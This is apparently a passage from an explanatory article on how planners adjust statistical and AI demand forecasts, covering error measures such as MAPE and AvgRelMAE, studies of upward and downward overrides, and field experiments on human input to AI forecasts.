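# Judgmental adjustment of statistical forecasts and human oversight of AI predictions

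## What forecast adjustment is and how to tell whether it helped

Judgmental adjustment is the practice of changing a statistical model's forecast because of something a person knows or believes. It is most common in companies that make, distribute or sell goods. These companies need to estimate demand for each product, often every week or month, and usually have too many products for their staff to forecast one by one. Software therefore produces an initial forecast for every product, called the system forecast. People review some of these forecasts and change the ones they disagree with. Each change is called an adjustment or override, and it is positive if it raises the forecast and negative if it lowers it. The forecast the company ends up using is called the final forecast. Researchers have measured the results of such changes since the 1980s. The question of whether a person's change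 improved the forecast also arises wherever people can alter an AI system's prediction.

### The routine, and the case for and against it

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, observed how four supply-chain companies adjusted their forecasts. At the start of each period, software produced the system forecasts using simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which projects a product's demand from its past sales and gives recent sales more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met, compared these forecasts with promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock reports and customer information, and agreed on the final forecasts.

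This takes a good deal of time. One of the companies, a pharmaceutical firm, held 17 review meetings a month, which used up about 80 person-hours, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. A food manufacturer adjusted 91% of its forecasts. A retailer with more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week adjusted about 8%. The routine continues where AI has replaced the older models, as at the multinational retailer in Walton College of Business' *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*

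The main reason for allowing overrides is private information, which is anything relevant that the reviewer knows and the model has not used. A model that works only from past sales has no input for next month's promotion or the loss of a large customer. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula leaves out. The clinician is right to overrule the formula. But a broken leg is an objective fact, easy to establish and closely tied to staying at home. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence of that quality, and so should rarely overrule a valid mechanical prediction. In a planning meeting, a signed contract for a half-price promotion may count as a broken leg, but a feeling that sales look weak does not.

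The main worry is that people see patterns in noise. Sales rise and fall for reasons nobody can forecast, but a planner who looks hard at a graph will usually find an explanation for the latest movement. Fildes and Goodwin retell Nassim Taleb's story about the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. The price of US Treasury bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts although they had no extra information, apparently because they mistook random variation for a pattern. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept doing this even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

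Company data suggest that private information plays a smaller part in forecast adjustments than planners think. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues. However, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses proprietary data from a large retailer, reports that selective overrides helped when sales history was short or uncertainty was high, but that managers did harm when they acted under pressure from stakeholders.

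### Scoring a single adjustment

Any given override could plausibly make a forecast better or worse, so a company has to compare the accuracy of its adjusted forecasts with that of the original statistical forecasts. Practitioners call this comparison "forecast value added".

The first step, before anyone makes a forecast, is to define the quantity being forecast. At a retailer described by Fildes and Goodwin, positive adjustments appeared to raise the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters had often not been estimating likely sales. They might raise a system forecast from 500 to 550 because they wanted a stock level that demand would seldom exceed, and they called the result a forecast. Such a figure will look too high when measured against actual sales, even when it works as a stock level. Fildes and Goodwin advise estimating the most likely demand first, and only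 then allowing for the relative costs of too much and too little stock.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for pharmaceutical forecasting software, point out that recorded sales can fall short of demand when stock runs out. This can make a bad override look perfect. Suppose customers want 100 units and the system forecasts 100, but a planner lowers the forecast to 80, and the company stocks and sells 80. Measured against recorded sales, the planner's forecast was exactly right and the system's was 25% too high.

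Next, the company must store both the system forecast and the final one. If it overwrites the first with the second, nobody can later tell whether the model or the planner made an error. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would keep the original value and the signed adjustment for every revision. They would also declare in advance how later corrections to the sales record affect the score, since an invoice corrected in March may belong to January.

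Then the company waits for the outcome. Demand forecasting is fortunate in this respect, because the same sales figure can score both forecasts, whereas many decisions that people review never yield an outcome to score. When the figure arrives, the analyst compares the two errors on the same case. The usual unit is the absolute percentage error:

absolute percentage error = 100 × |actual − forecast| / actual

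If a planner raises a system forecast of 600 units to 650 and actual sales are 580, the system forecast missed by 20 units (3.4% of sales) and the final forecast missed by 70 (12.1%). The system forecast was already too high, so raising it was a wrong-sided adjustment, one that moves the forecast away from the outcome and therefore always reduces accuracy.

An adjustment in the right direction can still make the forecast worse if the planner overshoots. If sales had been 630, the system forecast of 600 would have been 30 too low, and any final forecast between 600 and 660 would have reduced the error. Raising the forecast to 650 would have cut the error to 20, but raising it to 680 would have increased it to 50. In general, a change in the right direction improves the forecast as long as it is less than twice the size of the original error.

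### Averaging over many products

A single case is weak evidence about a planner, so analysts combine the absolute percentage errors from many cases. They can take the mean (MAPE) or the median (MdAPE). Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, describe the MAPE as the most popular measure in practice. For the same set of overrides, one measure can show that accuracy improved while the other shows that it worsened. In the following example, each of five products sells 100 units.

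| Product | System forecast | Error | Final forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 10% | 105 | 5% |
| B | 90 | 10% | 95 | 5% |
| C | 120 | 20% | 108 | 8% |
| D | 80 | 20% | 92 | 8% |
| E | 100 | 0% | 160 | 60% |
| Mean (MAPE) | | 12% | | 17.2% |
| Median (MdAPE) | | 10% | | 8% |

The planner improved four forecasts and made the fifth, which had been exactly right, worse. The MAPE worsens because the single error of 60 points outweighs the four gains. The MdAPE improves because the median ignores the size of the largest error. Both figures are correct. A company that loses little from an occasional large error may care more about the MdAPE, but one that would be left with a large unsold stock of product E should look at the MAPE.

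Davydenko and Fildes found the same conflict in real data. They studied 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products at a European maker of household and personal care goods, where staff had adjusted 69% of the forecasts. Across all adjusted forecasts, the adjustments raised the MAPE from 34.5% to 37.2%, even with the most extreme 2% of values removed, but lowered the MdAPE from 25.0% to 20.0%. A manager would therefore discourage adjustments after seeing the MAPE but encourage them after seeing the MdAPE.

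A further problem affects any measure built on percentage errors. If sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. But when the forecast is fixed and sales vary, misses of the same size give different percentages, because the error is divided by actual sales. Suppose the forecast is 100. If sales turn out to be 150, the forecast was 50 units too low and the error is 33%. If sales turn out to be 50, the forecast was 50 units too high and the error is 100%. A forecast that is too low can never have an error above 100%, because it cannot go below zero, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. When sales are zero, the percentage error is undefined.

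A forecaster can therefore improve the MAPE by forecasting low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The sensible forecast is 30, which misses by 10 units on average. A forecast of 22 misses by 11.6 units on average, but its MAPE is about 38%, compared with 44% for the forecast of 30.

In the household-goods data, the MAPE made positive adjustments look worse than they were and negative ones look better, because it divides each error by actual demand. The most damaging positive adjustments tended to come in months when demand was low, so dividing by a small number inflated the harm. The most damaging negative adjustments came when demand was higher, so dividing by a larger number reduced it. Any MAPE-based finding that planners are bad at raising forecasts needs checking against another measure.

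Davydenko and Fildes propose one. For each product, the analyst computes the mean absolute error in units (the MAE) of the final forecasts and of the system forecasts, and divides the first by the second. A ratio *r* of 0.8 means that adjustment reduced that product's average error by a fifth. The analyst then combines the ratios across products with a geometric mean, weighting each product by its number of forecasts *n*:

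AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ *n* ln *r* / Σ *n* )

A result below 1 means that the adjustments helped on average. The geometric mean treats halving the error on one product and doubling it on another as equal and opposite, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which would suggest that the adjustments did harm.

On the household-goods data, the measure came to 0.90, an average improvement of 10%. Negative adjustments improved accuracy by 29% and positive ones by 4%. Negative adjustments therefore still helped more under this measure, but positive ones no longer appeared to reduce accuracy. Negative adjustments also helped more often, with 66% of them bringing the forecast closer to the outcome, compared with 53.5% of positive ones.

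The measure assumes that an error's cost to the company is proportional to the size of the error in units. It also needs several forecasts per product, preferably five or more, and it fails if a product's system forecasts were all exactly right. It could not score the five products in the table because the system error on product E was zero.

### Why the comparison has to be on the same case

Planners choose which forecasts to change, and the ones they choose may have been unusually hard to make, or unusually inaccurate, to begin with. Comparing the accuracy of changed and unchanged forecasts is therefore a misleading way to judge whether adjustment helped.

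The 2006 figures from Fildes and colleagues show how misleading the shortcut can be. At the retailer, planners lowered system forecasts that were especially inaccurate and cut their MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, removing almost a third of the error. The shortcut makes this look harmful, because the forecasts that planners left alone had a MAPE of 19.3%. At the three manufacturers, it makes raising forecasts look helpful, since the raised forecasts ended with a MAPE of 39.6% and those left alone had one of 60.5%. But the raised forecasts had a MAPE of only 29.1% before planners adjusted them, so the adjustments increased their error on this measure.

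Comparing the system forecast with the final forecast on each case removes the problem, at least for the cases planners chose to adjust. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had adjusted the others, so a good record on a few selected overrides is a weak reason to ask the same people to override more.

### Accuracy and profit

Companies forecast to make money, but comparing the statistical and adjusted forecasts for the same case with actual sales shows only which was more accurate. The company acted on only one of them, so nobody observes the profit the other would have brought, and it takes an experiment to find out which forecast is more profitable.

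*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where an algorithm used forecasts to manage inventory. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, managed by 24 merchants. The algorithm ran without human intervention for one group of products, while merchants could override its input forecasts for the other. The groups were similar beforehand in profit margin, inventory, supplier size and share of new, growing products. Overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation.

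The gain from overrides varied widely across products. In the paper's web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank products by the gross margin each earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the net gain from overrides and the top three tenths for 107%, so overrides on the remaining products lost money overall. The clearest losses were in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. Overrides were also more profitable on products from large suppliers, and much more profitable on products in their growth stage, although growth-stage products made up only 3% of the range. The researchers treat margin as a sign of the merchant's motivation to get the forecast right, growth stage as a sign of opportunity to improve it, and supplier size as a sign of ability.

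The overrides' effect on accuracy only partly matched their effect on profit. They cut the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses, here scaled by the number of stores) from 5.98 to 2.35 on growth products and from 2.55 to 1.81 on high-margin products. The error fell by 0.15 on products from large suppliers and by 0.08 on products from small suppliers, but neither fall, nor the difference between them, could be distinguished from chance. The profit gain was clearly larger on products from large suppliers, and a company that scored its merchants on accuracy alone would have missed this benefit.

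The appendix also sets out how much private information an override needs before it helps. Let ε be the error in the system forecast, that is, forecast minus demand, and η the merchant's change. Then

var(final error) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term increases the error variance, because every round of changes adds variation of its own. The third term reduces it only if it is negative, which happens when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any consistent bias, accuracy improves only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). A merchant who has useful information but responds to it too inconsistently can therefore still make the forecast worse. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term subtracted 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768.

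An earlier experiment in the same trade had the opposite result. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, found that overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profit by 5.77%. Merchants in that experiment overrode the tool's decisions, whereas in the later one they changed a forecast that the algorithm then used. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the earlier trial, had suggested a similar division of labour, in which buyers might choose which products to stock and the algorithm would use their choices to allocate inventory among the stores. The two results fit that advice but do not prove it, since neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly. Merchants raised profit on growth-stage products in both experiments.

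## When to override a statistical forecast: the 2009 study of four companies

The spare-parts experiments measured the combined effect of many overrides, but a planner looking at a single forecast needs to know which kinds of override tend to help. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with their outcomes at four supply-chain companies. At three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger gains, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

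The most detailed figures come from the 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, an earlier version of the study. The published version differs on at least one result, so it is safer to treat the working paper's figures as approximate.

### The data

Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast each product's sales monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and supplied data on two groups of products.

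| Company | Forecasts | Share adjusted | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% | 213 |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% | 296 |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% | 244 |
| Retailer, first group | 12,400 | 14% | 191 |
| Retailer, second group | 43,340 | 8% | 592 |
| Total | 66,068 | 19% | 1,536 |

The retailer accounts for 84% of the forecasts but fewer than half of the adjustments, and its planners behaved differently, so the researchers analysed it separately. Every forecast was for one period ahead. The researchers left out cases where sales or the system forecast fell below 10 units, so the results do not cover slow-moving products.

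Planners made bigger changes when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. At the manufacturers, the median raise was 20% of the system forecast and the median cut was 14%. At the retailer, the figures were 33% and 27%.

### Raising and lowering forecasts

The working paper reports the following errors before and after adjustment. Its MAPE leaves out the most extreme 2% of errors.

| Adjustment | Cases | MAPE before and after | MdAPE before and after |
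|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts reduced both the median and the mean error at every company. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean rose, which suggests that a minority of very bad raises outweighed modest gains from the rest. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) also exaggerates the harm from raising forecasts, as the household-goods data showed.

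According to Davydenko and Fildes, the published paper found that positive adjustments made no significant difference to the MAPE, whereas the working paper had found that they significantly worsened it. The choice of test may explain the change. The working paper used a t-test, which compares means, while the published paper used a rank test, which is much less sensitive to a few enormous errors.

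Fildes and Goodwin report in their 2007 article that the manufacturers' upward and downward adjustments together reduced the MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. They add that banning upward adjustments would have increased the gain to more than 20 points. That figure appears to count only the forecasts that planners lowered, where the error fell by 20.3 points. If the forecasts that planners raised had instead been left at the system's figure and included in the average, the gain would have been about 9 points.

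Most of the damage to accuracy came from raising forecasts that were already too high. The next table divides the manufacturers' adjustments by where the adjusted forecasts ended up and gives the average change in percentage error for each group.

| Result of the adjustment | Share of raises | Change in error | Share of cuts | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, stopped short of actual sales | 34% | −16 points | 47% | −47 points |
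| Right direction, went past actual sales | 32% | +8 points | 25% | −15 points |
| Wrong direction | 34% | +44 points | 28% | +11 points |

Cuts to forecasts that were already too low were almost as common as raises to forecasts that were already too high, but they harmed accuracy only a quarter as much. One reason is that a cut cannot take a forecast below zero, while a raise has no upper limit.

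Of the manufacturers' adjustments made straight after a wrong-sided one, 33% were wrong-sided too, and among raises the share was 43%. This casts doubt on the defence that a raise was wrong-sided only because the promotion worked a month late, since the next month's adjustment should then usually have been right.

The manufacturers' planners were better at choosing which forecasts to raise than at deciding how far to raise them. The system forecasts they raised had been too low by a median of 9.8% of sales. The adjusted forecasts were too high by a median of 9.4%, so the planners had raised them roughly twice as far as they should have. They were much better at judging how far to lower forecasts, and their cuts changed the median error from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

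### Large and small adjustments

Within each company, Fildes and colleagues also split upward and downward adjustments separately at the median size and counted how often planners had moved the forecast in the right direction.

| Share in the right direction | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
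| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin argue that large adjustments take courage because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so planners make them only when they have good information, such as a confirmed promotion. Planners may make small adjustments to hedge when their information is doubtful, or to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts than the later ones because they get tired.

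The explanation is plausible, but the study used the size of the adjustment as a stand-in for the quality of the planners' information, which it did not observe. Large adjustments could also do well because planners make them when the system forecast is obviously wrong, which they could notice without any private information.

The larger the adjustment, the more the final forecast tended to be biased upward, so a planner with strong evidence that sales will rise is probably right about the direction but may still overstate the amount. Adjustments helped more on products with steady sales than on those with volatile sales, even though volatile sales give planners more movements to react to.

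### The retailer's forecasts

The retailer's upward adjustments look very poor, partly because its planners often entered stock levels as forecasts. Half of the adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but overshot actual sales.

The data fit this account. On the products whose forecasts planners raised, the system forecast had a median error of zero, so there was no general shortfall to correct. The final forecasts were too high by a median of 39%. Planners who added a safety margin to a sound forecast would produce this pattern, but so would planners who were too optimistic. The errors also tended to repeat, as they would if planners routinely added a safety margin. A model using the system forecast and the previous two periods' sales and errors explained between 41% and 77% of the variation in the retailer's final errors, compared with 8% to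 25% at the manufacturers.

Even if the figures were really stock levels, they may not have been good ones. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, given the costs of holding stock and of disappointing customers. The planners also hadn't checked whether their changes left the company with too much or too little stock. They were estimating the effect of promotions and setting a safety margin in one step, which is harder than doing each separately.

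### Optimism, incentives and recency

Fildes and Goodwin think optimism is the most likely reason upward adjustments do worse than downward ones. Planners may expect too much of a promotion, and colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them.

If planners were optimistic in general, they would also cut forecasts too little. About two-thirds of the manufacturers' cuts in the right direction were too small, which the researchers count as further evidence of optimism, though planners could equally have been staying too close to the system forecast. But when cuts in the wrong direction are included, only 46% of the lowered forecasts ended up above actual sales. Optimism therefore seems to affect planners mainly when they expect good news.

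Incentives can favor high or low forecasts. The pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast high, yet its adjusted forecasts were the least biased of the four companies'. In a US survey that Fildes and colleagues cite, 70% of respondents preferred to forecast low. Incentives may explain a bias at one company, such as the retailer, but they are a weak explanation for a pattern that several companies share.

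Planners also paid close attention to the latest movement in sales and often ignored older data. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement were the most successful, reducing the MdAPE by 6.1 points after a rise in sales and 12.1 points after a fall. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. The preference for recent data probably harmed the models more than the adjustments, because some companies fitted their statistical methods to only six months of sales, too little to reveal a seasonal pattern.

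### How much of the gain came from weak models

An adjustment can improve a forecast because the planner has information the model lacks, or because the model is poor. Comparing the statistical and adjusted forecasts with a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, helps distinguish these two causes.

At the retailer, the naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales, beat the system forecast whether planners had raised the system forecast, lowered it or left it alone. Where planners lowered it, the naive forecast would have had a MAPE of 24.5%, better than the planners' 28.5%, so the apparent value of these cuts may not have come from private information at all. However, the latest sales figure was still provisional when planners made their forecasts.

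The evidence for the manufacturers' downward adjustments is stronger. The MAPE was 46.9% for the system forecast, 41.4% for the naive forecast and 26.6% for the planners' final forecast, so the planners were adding something that recent sales alone did not provide. However, Fildes and colleagues describe all the companies' models as far from best practice, and the companies had not tuned them to their own data. A company with a better model should expect to gain less from similar overrides.

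### Four remedies

Fildes and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could have improved the planners' adjustments. They fitted a model to each company's earlier forecasts and tested it on roughly the last fifth of the data. The table gives the MAPE for that last fifth.

| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System forecast | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
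| Final forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Halve every adjustment | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Reweight with a fitted model | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |
| Block the smallest half | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Remove half of the wrong-sided adjustments | 35.0% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 21.7% |

Halving the planner's adjustment comes from a rule known as "50% model, 50% manager". Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, found that combining a model's forecast with a manager's beat either alone in five business forecasting situations. The combination explained more of the variation in outcomes, with an R² on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast. The rule was meant for independent forecasts, but the planners in the four companies had already seen the system forecast. Averaging the system and final forecasts therefore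 halves the planner's change, which is a form of damping.

Halving the planners' adjustments helped when they had raised the forecast and hurt when they had lowered it. But the manufacturers' mean error of 49.3% after halving is too high to take literally. A forecast halfway between two others cannot have a larger mean error than the average of theirs on the same cases, which here would be 41.2%. The researchers may have trimmed different extreme cases for each method. Halving slightly reduced the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) of these forecasts, from 18.3% to 16.9%, although Fildes and colleagues attribute this to only one of the three manufacturers.

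The fitted model shows more clearly why the two directions need different treatment. It has the form

corrected forecast = *a* × system forecast + *b* × adjustment

where the adjustment is the final forecast minus the system forecast. If planners had judged their changes perfectly, *a* and *b* would both be 1. For the manufacturers' raises, the fitted values were 0.987 and 0.450. For their cuts, they were 0.995 and 0.989. A planner's change from 1,000 to 1,200 units would therefore become a forecast of about 1,077, while a change from 1,000 to 800 would stay almost as it was, at 797. The retailer's planners overdid both, with *b* at 0.272 for raises and 0.622 for cuts.

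Reweighting had the lowest or joint lowest MAPE of the four remedies in every column. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, its MAPE was still no lower than that of the unadjusted system forecast, although its MdAPE was lower (18.9% against 21.0%).

A company can't choose to remove half of its wrong-sided adjustments, because it doesn't know which ones are wrong-sided until the sales figures arrive. The researchers removed half of them at random to estimate how much accuracy might improve with better market information. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, this reduced MAPE by 7.5 points.

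Blocking small adjustments was the least successful remedy. It made the MAPE worse in three of the four columns and barely changed it in the other. This seems to conflict with the published paper's statement that smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy, but the two are compatible if "often" refers to the number of bad adjustments. In the working paper, 45% of the manufacturers' smaller raises and 64% of the retailer's were in the wrong direction, but the good ones could still make up for the damage on average. Blocking also reduced the MdAPE for raises in both groups, from 21.7% to 20.0% at the manufacturers and from 41.8% to 35.6% at the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin give a better-supported reason to discourage small adjustments, which is that they take up time for little benefit. Any ban should probably apply only to raises, since blocking small cuts made the average error worse in both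 groups.

### Evidence from other companies

A later analysis of six studies by Fildes and colleagues again found that raises to forecasts were more likely to make them worse, and that cuts usually helped, especially large ones. Overall, adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias also worked in these studies.

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee found less favourable results for overrides at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands, in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010). The company's head office produced model forecasts and sent them to about 50 local experts, who then gave their own. The experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. Davydenko and Fildes object that this comparison used squared percentage errors,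 which are even more sensitive than the MAPE to months with low sales. The model's forecasts may also have been harder to improve on, because each month the software re-estimated several kinds of model and chose one by its recent performance, while the four companies in the 2009 study used simple, untuned methods.

The two bodies of work largely agree on damping. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that giving the expert's change less weight improved accuracy. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) could largely predict the experts' changes, and an expert's own earlier adjustment carried about three times the weight of the model's past errors. This suggests that the changes were partly habit, because changes that respond to new information should be harder to predict.

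Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, found that experts who moved further from the model made larger errors, and described this as contradicting the 2009 study. But they compared average deviations and average errors across 194 combinations of country and product category, without subtracting the model's error on the same cases. Products that are hard to forecast could produce both large deviations and large errors even if the experts were improving on the model, so the result does not show that large overrides made forecasts worse.

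Many of those deviations may not have been overrides. In a survey of 42 of the company's experts, 22 did not use the model's forecast as an input. Legerstee, Franses and Paap point out in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?* (2011) that an expert who ignores the model is not adjusting its forecast, so the gap between the two forecasts is little evidence of how good adjustments are. At the four companies in the 2009 study, by contrast, review meetings started from the system forecast.

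Flores, Önkal and Sanders each commented on the 2009 study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In *Comments on “Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments”*, Önkal (2009) shared the researchers' doubts about automatic corrections such as reweighting. If planners know that software will shrink their upward adjustments, they can enter larger ones to compensate, or stop taking care over them. Önkal was also surprised that the planners knew so little about statistical forecasting. They did not know of alternative methods and had no reliable record of past errors, so Önkal asked, "how could they NOT adjust the given forecasts?" Önkal recommended regular training and feedback, which would give planners some basis for deciding when to leave a forecast alone.

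## When to override a forecast made by an AI system

Some of the accuracy that planners added in the 2009 study may have come from correcting weak models, and a better model leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Many AI systems also use information that once reached a forecast only through people, such as promotion schedules and the weather. Planners may therefore have little left to add.

### Thirty million forecasts at a European retailer

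In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million AI forecasts for a large European retailer, each covering one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners could adjust the forecasts, but on average their adjustments did not improve accuracy. Large positive adjustments were common and often inaccurate, while large negative ones were rarer and generally more accurate. The 2009 study found the same difference between raising and lowering forecasts.

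Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and half of the changes helped, according to KLU's summary, *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. The study began as doctoral research at the university. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the AI system had already taken into account. But when they knew something the system did not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%. The average effect of zero therefore seems to combine useful overrides with harmful ones.

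A better model may be part of the reason the planners added less than those in the 2009 study, but the forecasts in the two studies were also for different things. Daily sales in a single shop are much noisier than a manufacturer's monthly sales.

### A field experiment with 1,888 products

The retailer's planners chose which forecasts to change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, instead randomly assigned products to different amounts of human input. They ran the experiment at a multinational consumer goods maker that was forecasting weekly demand from one of China's largest online retailers. The AI system combined a neural network with ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Its inputs included past demand, scheduled promotions and the online retailer's own demand signals.

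The system produced each forecast in six steps. For 873 products, it ran without human input. For another 746, forecasters could intervene at the two steps where the system estimated the retailer's share of total demand and set the weight given to the retailer's own forecast. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail.

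The researchers classed products launched within the previous six months as high-uncertainty and older ones as low-uncertainty. The table shows their estimated average error for each group, where 0.50 means 50%.

| Products and horizon | No human input | Input at two steps | Input at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
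| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Human input helped most on established products at the long horizon, where input at all six steps cut the error by 51%. On new products, input at all six steps more than doubled the error at both horizons. For established products two weeks ahead, input at two steps cut the error by 39%, but input at all six made no clear difference.

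Revilla and colleagues argue that people forecasting a few weeks ahead tend to mistake noise for signal. Over longer horizons, they pay less attention to the latest figures and can use what they know about a product's life cycle. For a new product, people have little history to draw on, whereas the AI system can use patterns from related products.

The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. The researchers analysed only the last of the experiment's 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They also describe the 13-week measure partly as a ratio of forecast to actual demand, which would make a perfect score 1 rather than 0. If so, input at all six steps would still give the best result for established products and the worst for new ones, but it would cut error for established products by about 63% rather than 51%.

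Other evidence on new products is more favourable to human judgment. The spare-parts merchants studied by Kesavan and colleagues added the most profit on products in their growth stage. *Predictably Unpredictable?* reports results from Canyon Bicycles, which must forecast demand for products with no sales history. A machine-learning model that used data on comparable past products had 24% lower error than human judgment alone. Adding the experts' forecasts to the model reduced the error by a further 14%. A short sales history is therefore a poor reason to exclude people, since how much they know about a new product varies widely.

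### How people react to errors from an AI system

Planners may respond differently to a forecast because an AI system made it, even when they have useful information. In a 2026 paper, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius tested this with two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

In the laboratory, telling people that a forecast came from AI had no significant effect by itself. But when the forecasts were poor, people adjusted them more if they were labeled as AI. The retailer's staff also reacted more strongly to poor AI forecasts, and they made larger adjustments to AI forecasts overall. According to Walton College of Business, people made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved, and they tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low.

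The researchers' explanation is that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. The laboratory results support this better than the field results, because the retailer changed the forecasting method and the method's name at the same time. Staff may have made larger adjustments simply because the system was unfamiliar.

These results concern the size of adjustments, and a larger adjustment can make a forecast better or worse. If two systems have made the same errors, their forecasts need the same correction, so someone who corrects one more because of its name must be getting at least one of them wrong. A planner should therefore look at the system's record. Months of forecasts that were 10% too high are a reason to lower the next one, but a single large error may be chance.

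### When the reviewer and the AI share information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically when human input helps. In its model, there are many clues about the quantity to be forecast, each equal to the true value plus an independent random error. The AI system and the reviewer each average the clues they have. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so an average of four clues is twice as precise as an average of two.

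The reviewer may already have some of the AI's clues, and Amin and colleagues call the share of the AI's clues for which this is true the overlap, λ. A reviewer who accounted for the overlap could never make the forecast worse on average. But people often treat two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, an error called correlation neglect. A reviewer who does this weights each opinion in proportion to its precision, and so counts every shared clue twice.

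The numbers in this example are invented. Each clue has an error variance of 1. The AI averages four clues, which gives a variance of 0.25, and the reviewer averages two, which gives 0.5. The reviewer then combines the two opinions as if they were independent, giving the AI's a weight of 4/6 and their own 2/6. Each clue gets a weight of 1/6, or 2/6 if both the AI and the reviewer have it. The variance of the result is the sum of the squared weights.

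| Reviewer's two clues | Variance after review | Variance if the reviewer allowed for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both new to the AI | 6/36 = 0.167 | 0.167 |
| One new to the AI | 8/36 = 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Neither new to the AI | 10/36 = 0.278 | 0.250 |

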